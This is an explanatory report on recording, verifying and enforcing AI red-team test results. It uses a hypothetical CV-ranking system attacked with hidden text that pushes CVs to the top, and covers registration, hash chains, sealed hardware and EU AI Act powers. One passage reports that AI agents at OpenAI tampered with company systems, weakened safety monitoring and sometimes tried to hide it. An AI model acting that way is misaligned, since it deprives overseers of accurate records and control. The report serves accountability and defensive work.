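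STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives the most detail on reporting. It has 28 criteria, each scored zero, half a point or one point. A report must explain the threat, identify the model version and list the active safeguards. It must state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the developer set those thresholds before the test. It must also give the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty in the results, and how well graders agreed. If testers tried to get past the safeguards, the report must describe how rigorous the attempts were, for example by giving the hours worked.

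Two of STREAM's less obvious criteria would also improve the CV company's record. One covers notable disagreements over what the results mean, and the other covers how long staff had to interpret them before release. An inspector would want to know if one of the outside testers had objected to the three-place rule, or if the company had signed the retest an hour after it finished.

STREAM has clear limits, most of which McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Version 1 covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on chemical and biological risks, and meeting it isn't enough to document red teaming. Its criteria apply to the report, not the test, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report describes it honestly. It requires one example question and answer, but an inspector would want all of them. It also has no criteria for repairs or retests.

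Inspect has nearly the opposite strengths. It is open-source testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a log holds the model's name and settings, the versions of the software packages, and the exact version of the test code, with a warning if someone had changed the code without saving the change to its history. It can also hold each sample's input, messages, output, scores and errors. If someone later edits a score, the log keeps the old value with the editor's name and a reason. No listed field is specifically for the threat, the pass criterion, the repair or the person who signed, but a company could put these in the general field for extra information.

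UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect stores the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that caused errors. Those raw requests would prove that the markers were around each CV when it reached the model. A company that wants all of them has to switch on full logging before the test, since it can't recover them afterwards. Logging software also has bugs, so a record should include the version of the logging tool. UK AISI has fixed one bug that let an agent's commands bypass the transcript and another that left out some samples when a program read the log.

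Official standards are further behind on adversarial tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft voluntary guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In August 2026 it released a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An international network of government AI institutes published a guide to automated evaluations in July 2026, but it explicitly excludes red teaming and leaves agent tests to other documents (NAAIMES, 2026).

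The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a document that fits better. ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, on red teaming, will cover how to plan and carry out an assessment. It became a project in April 2025, and *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN, lists it as a planned document. ISO and IEC have already published a separate part, a general overview of AI testing (ISO/IEC, 2025), which refers to an older series of standards on software testing and its documentation.

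| Standard or format | What it covers | What the CV company would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Threat, version, safeguards, thresholds, scoring, uncertainty | Every attempt, raw outputs, repair, retest |
| Inspect logs (UK AISI) | Settings, code version, inputs, outputs, scores, errors, later edits | Threat, pass criterion, testers' skill and time, repair, signature |
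| AI 800-2 draft (NIST) | Choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Most of what is specific to human attackers and break-ins |
| Guide to automated evaluations (NAAIMES) | Good practice for automated evaluations | Everything specific to red teaming |
| TS 42119-7 (ISO/IEC) | Terms, risks and methods for red teaming | Unknown until publication |

For now, the company's best option is probably to store the raw material with Inspect or a similar tool, and to write a short report based on it that follows STREAM and adds a signature and an account of the repair and retest.

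### What to keep raw and what to summarise

A good rule is to keep in raw form anything someone would need to reach a different conclusion from the company's. For the June 2028 test, the record would include the dated plan, the 40 texts and the later 24, the CVs and their order, the company's instructions to the model, all the rankings, the scoring script and its output for each attempt, and the instructions to the testers. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that mistakes in comparing or scoring attacks are often impossible to correct later unless the testers logged their data in great detail. They ran new experiments for their paper because existing logs weren't detailed enough.

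Other material can be shorter. An inspector needs to know the testers' relevant experience and the reasons for the repair, but doesn't need the testers' full employment history or every message the engineers exchanged. The company can also shrink the files without losing information. UK AISI reports that removing repeated messages and using better compression made the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller. Agent logs can still reach several gigabytes, but the rankings from the CV test would take up much less space.

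The company should decide separately what to keep and what to show to others. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the system's developer. The public might learn that 3% of attempts succeeded and that the company then changed how it separates CVs from instructions. A government body could see the texts themselves under suitable controls. ISED would leave jailbreak methods out of the public version but include a general description of the data and set-up. It also recommends disclosing the evaluator's relationship with the developer, so the company here would state that it paid the outside testers.

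### Repeating a test and reproducing its result

A good record always makes it possible to repeat a test by following the same steps. Reproducing the result, which means getting the same answer within the range that chance allows, also requires the same system. A record can't guarantee that, because the company rents its model and the AI developer can update or withdraw it. New York's repealed clause was realistic because it covered only the procedure.

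Suppose an authority repeats the 400 attempts in 2029, using the company's saved copy of version 2.1 with a newer model behind it. If 18 attempts succeed, the increase from 12 could easily be due to chance. If none succeeds, something has almost certainly changed, most likely because of the new model. At an unchanged success rate of 3%, the probability of no successes is about five in a million, assuming the attempts are independent. Neither outcome would show whether the company scored its 2028 test correctly. The authority needs the original outputs to check that, and anyone can score them again without access to the model.

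If the company's agreement with the AI developer provides for notice of new versions, the testers can use the notice period to run the same 400 attempts on the old model and the new one. If the old model again gives about 12 successes and the new one gives 40, the company knows that the new model caused the increase, not a slip in the procedure. If the model's files are available for anyone to download, the company can store a copy. Inspect can export the full configuration of an old run so that someone can start it again, but this restores only the settings, not a model that the developer has switched off.

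Agent tests are harder to reproduce even when the model hasn't changed. If the agent opened an applicant's portfolio page in June 2028, that page may be different or gone a year later, so the testers should save a copy of every page the agent visited and every reply it received from other software.

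## How can an outsider tell whether the records are complete and unaltered?

An outsider usually can't tell from the records alone. A company can alter a digital record without leaving a trace, and records that omit a test look the same as those of a company that never ran it. To check, an inspector needs something the company doesn't control, such as a test plan filed elsewhere before the test, or a digital fingerprint or second copy of the records held outside the company.

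Test records can mislead because someone changed them later, because some results were never recorded, or because the test was badly designed. The CV company's file for June 2028 shows a retest with no successes in 300 attempts. The original entry might have shown two successes, which a manager deleted a year later after a complaint. Or the company might have run the 300 attempts five times and recorded only the run that passed. Or the file might be complete and unaltered but describe a bad test, such as one using the company's scoring rule, which couldn't count a success for any CV that started in the top three. Most technical tools for protecting records deal with later changes, but they do much less about missing records and nothing about bad test design.

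### What five batches can hide

If each attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, a batch of 300 independent attempts has about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of containing no successes. A company that runs five batches has about a 72% chance (1 − (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰)⁵) of getting at least one with no successes. It could report only that batch, and every number in the report would be true. If the company reported all five batches, it would typically show seven or eight successes in 1,500 attempts, and the chance of showing none would be about 1 in 1,800.

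| True success rate | Chance that one batch of 300 is clean | Chance that at least one of five is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 72% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 1% |

The company's pass mark was 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% should fail, and would pass a single batch only 5% of the time. If the company can pick the best of five batches, the system passes 22% of the time, and the confidence drops from the promised 95% to 78%. Picking the best batch does little to help a system with a higher true rate, as the last row shows.

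A company can make fewer attempts by stopping each batch at the first success and starting again. At a true success rate of 0.5%, it would need about 700 attempts on average to get 300 in a row without a success, which a script could perhaps make in an afternoon. Finishing every batch would take about 1,350 attempts on average.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. An engineer may sincerely regard the first four batches as practice because the settings seemed wrong each time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting among the threats to AI evaluations, giving the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with positive results.

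### Registering the plan before the test

The first remedy is for the company to file its test plan with an outsider before the first attempt. The plan should state the number of attempts, the pass mark and what would justify starting again. The AI Act requires companies to define thresholds in advance but not to share them with anyone outside the company. The STREAM reporting standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, is stricter and gives full credit only if the developer registered in advance how it would interpret possible results, either publicly or with a credible third party.

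Registration is most convincing when the company couldn't have tried the test beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind ("p-hacking" means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result). The researchers tested 14 existing models, registered their full method on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models that didn't exist on that date. They had also decided in advance how to choose which future models would count. The CV company could register its next test before the AI developer releases a new version of the rented model.

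Test plans change, so a registry also needs a place to record amendments. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 logged amendments to one registered evaluation. It also reports that the researchers halted four defective launches and kept every negative result. An inspector who sees that many amendments should check which ones came after the results, but a registry that allowed none would push companies to change their plans in secret.

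*Reproducibility* (2025) argues for mandatory registration in AI research. It notes that researchers in other fields recommend registration even though it can make projects longer and more stressful. The burden on the CV company should be smaller because it already has to define its metrics and thresholds in advance.

A dishonest company could still run batches in private until one came out clean, then register a plan for that batch. An outsider can prevent this by supplying random numbers after registration to set the order of the CVs and the model's random choices. The company then has to run a new batch, which at a true rate of 0.5% again has only a 22% chance of being clean. The registry must also show every plan the company has registered, so that the company can't register five and report only one.

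### Numbering every run

Missing and invented results have been a problem in chemical and drug testing for decades. Industrial Bio-Test, a large American laboratory that tested products for manufacturers, gave regulators falsified results in the 1970s. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to investigate in 1976 after noticing inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies. A laboratory assistant later testified that a supervisor had made up body weights for rats where the laboratory had no measurements. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), some pesticides it had registered based on the laboratory's data needed lengthy retesting, and a court convicted three former laboratory officials of mail fraud and making false statements.

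US regulators responded with rules on good laboratory practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), a laboratory must have a quality assurance unit independent of the people running each study. The unit keeps a copy of every study plan and a master schedule listing each study's start date, status and director. It also inspects studies in progress and checks that the final reports reflect the raw data. The FDA instructs its inspectors to obtain the master schedule and select studies from it, so the laboratory can't offer only its best ones.

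The CV company would find it much harder to hide its five batches if it had to list each one on such a schedule. However, the laboratory rules exclude "basic exploratory studies", and the company might call the four batches it didn't like exploratory.

Drug manufacturers have less room to leave out test results. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) is non-binding guidance on the binding regulations for current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). In it, FDA condemns "testing into compliance", such as testing different samples until one passes, and says that disguising such tests as practice runs is a violation. All data must stay in the record, including failed results and obvious errors. A manufacturer can exclude a result from its decision only with a documented scientific justification, which must be kept with the result. FDA also tells laboratories to save data after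 each step rather than at the end of a series, and to investigate aborted runs.

For paper records, FDA suggests numbered sets of blank forms that the laboratory accounts for at the end. Test software can similarly number each run when it starts, before anyone knows the result. If the CV company's file contains only run 5, the inspector can ask for runs 1 to 4. If a tester stopped run 3 after one success, the file should contain the unfinished run and the reason for stopping. Numbering won't help the inspector find a run made on a private laptop outside the official software.

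Somebody also has to read the records. *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* (McDowall, 2025) recounts how Able Laboratories, a maker of generic medicines in New Jersey, passed several FDA inspections while its staff falsified test results. The inspectors had looked at paper records, which seemed adequate. In May 2005, after a tip from a whistleblower, four inspectors began a 29-day inspection of the site. The laboratory's software had an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted data, which nobody could switch off. The inspectors used it to trace how a result of 30.9%, in a test with a minimum of 90%, had become 102.8%.

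The company was bankrupt by October, but falsification continued in the industry. McDowall describes newer tricks, such as short runs "just to see" the results and instrument failures that give an excuse to start again. Both resemble the CV company's discarded batches, and an inspector would need to check the machines' logs as well as the test reports to find them.

### Write-once storage and trusted timestamps

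Once a run is in the record, the company has to prevent later changes or make them visible. Write-once storage prevents changes by blocking anyone from overwriting or erasing a file until its retention period ends. US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or for customers, long had to keep electronic records this way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) now also lets them use an ordinary business system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The system must be able to recreate the original of any record that someone changes or deletes.

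Some firms asked for a looser duty to have "appropriate systems and controls", but the SEC refused because it wanted a specific outcome it could test. The same approach would suit AI test records, since an inspector could pick an edited entry and ask to see the original. The SEC's staff rarely ask for the write-once copy, which is hard to search, unless they suspect alteration. A company could likewise work with a convenient copy of its test results and keep a write-once copy for disputes.

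The audit trail in the broker-dealer rule covers only the final records that the law requires, not drafts, and this limit would work badly for AI tests. If an AI law treated the signed report as the final record, a company could change the results as often as it liked before anyone signed.

The tested system should also be unable to write to the store, because AI agents have already weakened safety monitoring at a developer, as OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes earlier internal tests in which agents tampered with company systems and sometimes tried to hide it.

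A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date. The company calculates the file's fingerprint, or hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. It sends the fingerprint to an outside service, which adds the date and signs both. Nobody can work out the contents of a long file from its fingerprint, so the company can timestamp its plan without revealing its 40 hostile texts. The timestamp doesn't show whether the company had already run the test by then.

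### A chain of three entries

A hash chain links records so that changing one affects all the later ones. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version, in which software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous fingerprint. Real fingerprints made with this method have 64 characters, but those below are invented and shortened to four.

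| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the entry before | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: 300 attempts, pass only if none succeeds | GENESIS | a41c |
| 2 | Run 1: 2 successes in 300, fail | a41c | 7f09 |
| 3 | Run 2: no successes in 300, pass | 7f09 | c3e2 |

If a manager changes "2 successes" in entry 2 to "no successes", the entry's fingerprint might become 58bd. Entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 7f09, so a checking program reports a mismatch. The program also detects the deletion of entry 2, because entry 3 then follows entry 1, whose fingerprint is a41c.

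However, a manager who controls the whole file can put 58bd into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's fingerprint, which makes the forged chain consistent. An inspector can detect the forgery only if someone outside the company already holds the original final fingerprint, c3e2. The company could send the final fingerprint to a timestamping service or to its outside testers at the end of each day. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the audit trails of AI agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Until the company sends the day's fingerprint, it can still rewrite that day's entries undetected.

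The same gap lets a company cut entries off the end. If a third run fails and the company deletes that run's entry before sending the new fingerprint, the first three entries still form a valid chain. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes software that stores the chain's length and last fingerprint in a separate file, which can reveal such a cut. But that file is on the same machine as the chain, so somebody with full control of the machine could change both.

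A company could also keep two chains and show each inspector whichever one suits it. Public logs can prevent this if outsiders compare what they see. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works this way. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a log for AI decisions that uses similar mathematics but has no public service or outside witnesses, so it offers only local evidence.

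Even a well-anchored chain can't show that run 1 was the first run, that the testers entered the true result, or that the test was any good. But chaining takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports that each entry took tens of microseconds, so chaining all 1,200 rankings from the company's first round of tests in June 2028 would take a fraction of a second. The software also detected every change in 2,000 randomised trials, but that result follows almost automatically from how a chain works, and it is little evidence that the software would catch an attacker who can recalculate the whole chain.

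### Proof that a stated test ran on a stated model

Researchers have also tried to prove that a reported score came from a particular test on a particular model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how outsiders can check such an area remotely. The chip measures the code and data inside the area and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

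Schnabl and colleagues propose a method in which an auditor first agrees on the test with a regulator. The auditor then sends the encrypted test into the sealed area and the developer sends in the model, so neither sees the other's secrets. The sealed area runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. If the developer also runs the model for customers in a sealed area, those customers can later check that an answer came from the tested model. The CV company could use this check to show a doubtful inspector that it assessed applicants with the version in the file.

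The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud, with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The costs per 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) were:

| Set-up | Cost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed area on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no sealed area | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no sealed area | $0.12 | 202 |

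The sealed test therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the same work on an ordinary processor, and about 48 times as much as on a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 instead of 48, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the graphics processor, both without a sealed area. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

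The method has other limits. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original on the graphics processor. A proof about the compressed version is therefore weaker evidence about the original. Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack sealed areas. The CV company would need the AI developer's cooperation, since it rents the model and can't load it anywhere itself.

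The proof also leaves out much of what an inspector wants. The sealed area releases only one overall result, so nobody can rescore the test without the individual outputs. An auditor who supplies the test each time can count the runs, but a company that acts as its own auditor could run five sealed tests and publish only one. The chip will also sign a wrong result if the scoring rule is bad.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative to trusting the chip. They let someone prove a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can use them to prove that a model with fixed, secret weights (the numbers it learned in training) achieved a stated score on public test data. The computing power required varies with the model, and Schnabl and colleagues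 describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. It also suits some security tests poorly, because the company would have to publish its hostile texts.

### An outside copy

For a company that ranks CVs, a simpler option is probably better. An external evaluator can receive the plan before the test, keep its own copy of every numbered run, and give that copy directly to an authority. It's better still if the evaluator runs the tests, because it then sees the failed batches without relying on the company to send them. Unlike a hash chain or a sealed chip, an evaluator can also object to a bad design, and a competent one might have noticed the flaw in the three-place rule.

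The authority has to get the records from the evaluator, not from the company. The SEC made a similar mistake with Bernard Madoff, who ran a multi-billion-dollar investment fraud. In 1992, its examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which could independently show whether Madoff was really trading, but they got them from Madoff. The SEC's inspector general later testified to the US Senate that there was "an excellent chance" of uncovering the fraud that year if the examiners had gone to the depository (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

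According to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, a statement for one account showed $2.5 billion of shares in large American companies at the end of January 2005, while the depository's records showed that Madoff held less than $18 million of those shares. Kotz found that in another examination, staff drafted a letter asking a different independent body for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. The fraud lasted until Madoff confessed in December 2008. Write-once storage would have made no difference, because it preserves false statements too.

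An evaluator can also be dishonest. Industrial Bio-Test was an outside laboratory paid by manufacturers who wanted good results. An authority should therefore be able to inspect the evaluator too, and the contract should require the evaluator to keep its copy for as long as the company must keep its own.

The AI developer's bills provide some outside evidence, even without an evaluator. The developer charges the CV company for using the rented model and has no obvious reason to help it hide a failed test. Each attempt needs three rankings, so a batch of 300 attempts uses 900. If the company runs five batches on a separate account but records only one, the bill will cover 4,500 rankings, and an inspector can ask about the 3,600 missing from the file. If it tests on the same account that serves its customers, the extra rankings will probably be hard to distinguish from the customers' rankings.

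## How can regulators obtain the records and act on them?

An EU regulator can demand the CV company's test records, attack the system to test it, and take it off the market. But for a hiring system, no outsider has to read the records before sale, so they may go unread unless somebody complains. American authorities can demand similar records under ordinary consumer protection and court rules, even without a law on AI testing.

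### A complaint about one ranking

Suppose that on 10 December 2028 an employer uses version 2.2 of the CV-ranking system to fill an IT support job. A well-qualified applicant comes 41st out of 60. On 12 March 2029 she finds a forum post with a line of text that supposedly lifts any CV to the top of the list, and she complains to the market surveillance authority, as the AI Act allows anyone to do. At each step of the inquiry, the authority needs a different record:

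| Step | Record that matters most | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the complaint | Operational log for 10 December | Nobody can reconstruct the ranking, though the company may have deleted the log lawfully |
| Requesting the file | Signed reports on the June 2028 test and retest | The company can't show that version 2.2 resisted attack, and has probably broken its documentation duty |
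| Rescoring the test | The hostile texts and raw rankings | The authority has to trust the company's scoring; whether the company broke the law is unclear |
| Attacking the system | A saved copy of version 2.2 and its settings | The result applies only to the version on sale in 2029 |
| Ordering a repair | Earlier repairs and their retests | The authority can't tell whether the company has already tried the proposed repair and failed |
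| Setting a fine | The dated plan and the signed decision to release | The company will struggle to show that it took care |

### Requesting the file

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 21* states that, after a reasoned request, the provider must supply all the information and documentation needed to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also give access to any operational logs under its control.

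This wording puts the burden of proof on the company. It has to show that version 2.2 was resistant to hidden text, and without the retest it has little evidence. Having no technical documentation at all is itself a breach under Article 83. The authority can order the company to correct the breach and, if it doesn't, restrict or withdraw the system without proving that anything is wrong with the system itself.

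The authority should ask for the log first. The company has to keep it for only six months, so it could delete the entry as early as 10 June 2029, about 13 weeks after the complaint. If an inspector spends the spring reading the technical documentation, the entry may be gone before they ask for the log.

### Test data and source code

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authority "full access" to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as its work requires. This partly makes up for Annex IV, which seems to let the company describe its test data without filing it. The authority can therefore obtain the hostile texts used in testing, if they still exist.

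The company could object that AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines "testing data" as data for evaluating a system before it goes on the market, and that its system had been on sale for months by June 2028. The objection would probably fail because the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, the EU's general law on product checks, also lets authorities demand relevant documents and data.

Source code has stronger protection. The authority can obtain it only if it needs the code to assess the system and has already exhausted tests and checks based on the company's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Good test records therefore help a company keep its code private. The authority has no reason to ask for the filter's code if the raw rankings show whether the filter works. But if the file contains only "12 problems found and fixed", the authority can easily argue that the documentation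 is insufficient.

The scoring script arguably falls outside this protection because it is a testing tool and not part of the system. This matters because the script contains the three-place rule that missed successful attacks.

### The authority's own attack

Inspectors get some of the powers they need from the Market Surveillance Regulation, which applies wherever the AI Act has no specific rule, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) explain in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*. The regulation lets authorities acquire samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the Act lets them do so remotely. For example, an inspector could pose as a small employer, buy a licence for a CV-screening system and upload ten made-up CVs, and the seller would have no chance to prepare a special version for the inspection.

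Suppose the inspector makes 100 attempts in April 2029 and 8 succeed. The company's pass mark required confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. If the true rate were 1% and the attempts were independent, fewer than one in 100,000 such tests would produce 8 or more successes. The version on sale in April therefore falls short of the company's standard.

That doesn't show what happened in December, because the AI developer may have replaced the underlying model since then. To find out, the inspector needs the saved version or, failing that, the original rankings from the retest. If the inspector has made every appropriate effort and still can't get the information they need about the rented model, *Article 75, EU AI Act* lets the authority ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

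Under the amended Article 77, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can also get documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask that authority to organise a test. An equality body might ask whether the filter for invisible text harms disabled applicants, for example because accessible documents can contain descriptions that only screen readers pick up. The company's check on 200 honest CVs would help answer this only if some of them contained such descriptions.

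### Orders to repair or withdraw

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company would probably dispute that its system presents such a risk, since losing a place to a cheat is unfair but isn't obviously a violation of a fundamental right. The authority's case would be stronger if the flaw, or the repair, harmed a protected group. The authority can request the file under Article 21 even if the system presents no such risk.

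If the system doesn't comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers copies that customers already have and, for software, can mean disabling them. The company must correct every affected copy in the EU, not only those in the country where the applicant complained.

Fifteen working days is tight. In June 2028 two specialists spent five days each on testing, so a similar round would take a third of the time allowed, not counting repairs. A company that kept its 64 hostile texts could start retesting at once, though it would still need new ones.

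If the company does nothing, the authority must ban or restrict the system in its own country, or withdraw or recall it. The measure counts as justified if neither another member state nor the Commission objects within three months. Under *Article 82*, the authority can also order changes to a high-risk system that has complete records and complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

The procedure in Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. An authority could therefore open an evaluation of a hiring system today, but it could not enforce testing or documentation duties against the provider until December 2027.

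### Fines, and the price of a misleading answer

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and each member state adds its own rules. A provider that breaches its main duties, including those to draw up and keep documentation, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. In each case, the limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to small mid-caps.

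The separate fine for incomplete answers matters most when a company hands over only some of its records. If the authority asks for every run of the retest and the company sends only the batch with no failures, its answer is incomplete.

The fine for misleading a regulator may be too small to deter lying. Suppose a medium-sized company has a turnover of €20 million. Its maximum fine is €600,000 for a faulty system and €200,000 for a misleading answer. If an honest answer leads to the full €600,000 fine, and a lie leads to no fine if it goes undiscovered and €800,000 if it is discovered, lying costs less on average when the chance of discovery is below 75%. Real fines will usually be well below the maximum, and a company that lies also risks losing its customers. Authorities also have to consider how far the company cooperated and whether it acted intentionally or negligently, so a dated plan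 and an honest record of a failed test could reduce its fine.

### Who reads the file before sale?

Only the provider has to check that the CV-ranking system complies. It reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of compliance and registers the system in an EU database. The public entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, but not the test reports.

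The same is true of most uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and school admissions. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the rules on designating notified bodies currently concern only the biometric systems in that annex. Even for biometric systems, a provider that fully applies harmonised standards can choose to assess itself. Many products that use AI as a safety component, such as medical devices, need an outside assessment under their own product laws.

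Where a notified body is involved, it examines the technical documentation under Annex VII and can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. A competent notified body might well have caught the flaw in the three-place rule.

This scrutiny has limits. The provider pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as at Industrial Bio-Test. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, during which a rented language model might change many times. The notified body has to audit the provider periodically, but it may miss a weakness that appears between audits.

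Self-assessment is cheaper and faster than outside assessment, and it may be reasonable for systems with modest risks. But it means that no one outside the company reviews every file, so the company will learn how good its records are only when it has to defend them.

### When the AI Office is in charge

The CV company answers to a national authority because it built its system on another company's model. If the AI developer sold a CV-ranking system based on its own model, the AI Office alone would have authority over it. The 2026 amendments extended this authority to cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same corporate group, and to AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, including for systems covered by product safety laws and some law enforcement systems.

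The amendments also gave the AI Office detailed powers over these systems. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal them and question staff. It can order a company to explain its AI system and to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance. If a company refuses, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these powers closely resemble those of EU competition regulators.

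The power to order retention could have saved the log of 10 December. The Act gives national authorities no equivalent express power, so the CV company's supervisor would have to rely on national law or request the records quickly. The rules for general-purpose models don't include such a power either.

| | The CV company's system | An AI developer's hiring system, built on its own model | The general-purpose model itself |
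|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | National authority | AI Office | AI Office |
| Access to source code | Only if tests and documents prove insufficient | Only if tests and documents prove insufficient | As appropriate to the aims of an evaluation |
| Express power under the Act to order retention | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine for misleading information (large company) | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

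### Investigating a general-purpose model

For models, the AI Office can start with informal dialogue or go directly to a formal request. A request under the European Commission's *Article 91* can cover the documentation that developers must draw up and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. The Office can therefore ask for the raw outputs that Annex XI doesn't mention, if the developer still has them.

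Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts if the answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything the developer's own employees can access. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

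The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluation, which keeps the test questions secret. The Commission then has the only full record of the test, so it should record every attempt, including those that found nothing, as it expects developers to do.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, if the Commission makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market.

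Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is the same whether a developer breaks its main duties, refuses access to its model or supplies misleading information. A large developer therefore gains less by misleading the Commission than a similar-sized company would by misleading a national authority about a hiring system.

### What has become public so far

The AI Office titled its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading because they were not so simple. Article 91 requires model developers to supply what the Commission asks for, but the title could also suggest that answering is optional, as it is for a "simple request" under the AI Office's new powers over AI systems.

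Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the requests to AI developers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright but didn't name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients and two parallel tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency.

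Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. No fine or recall under these powers seems to have become public by early December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the Commission will ask for raw test records or accept descriptions.

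### Demands under general American law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

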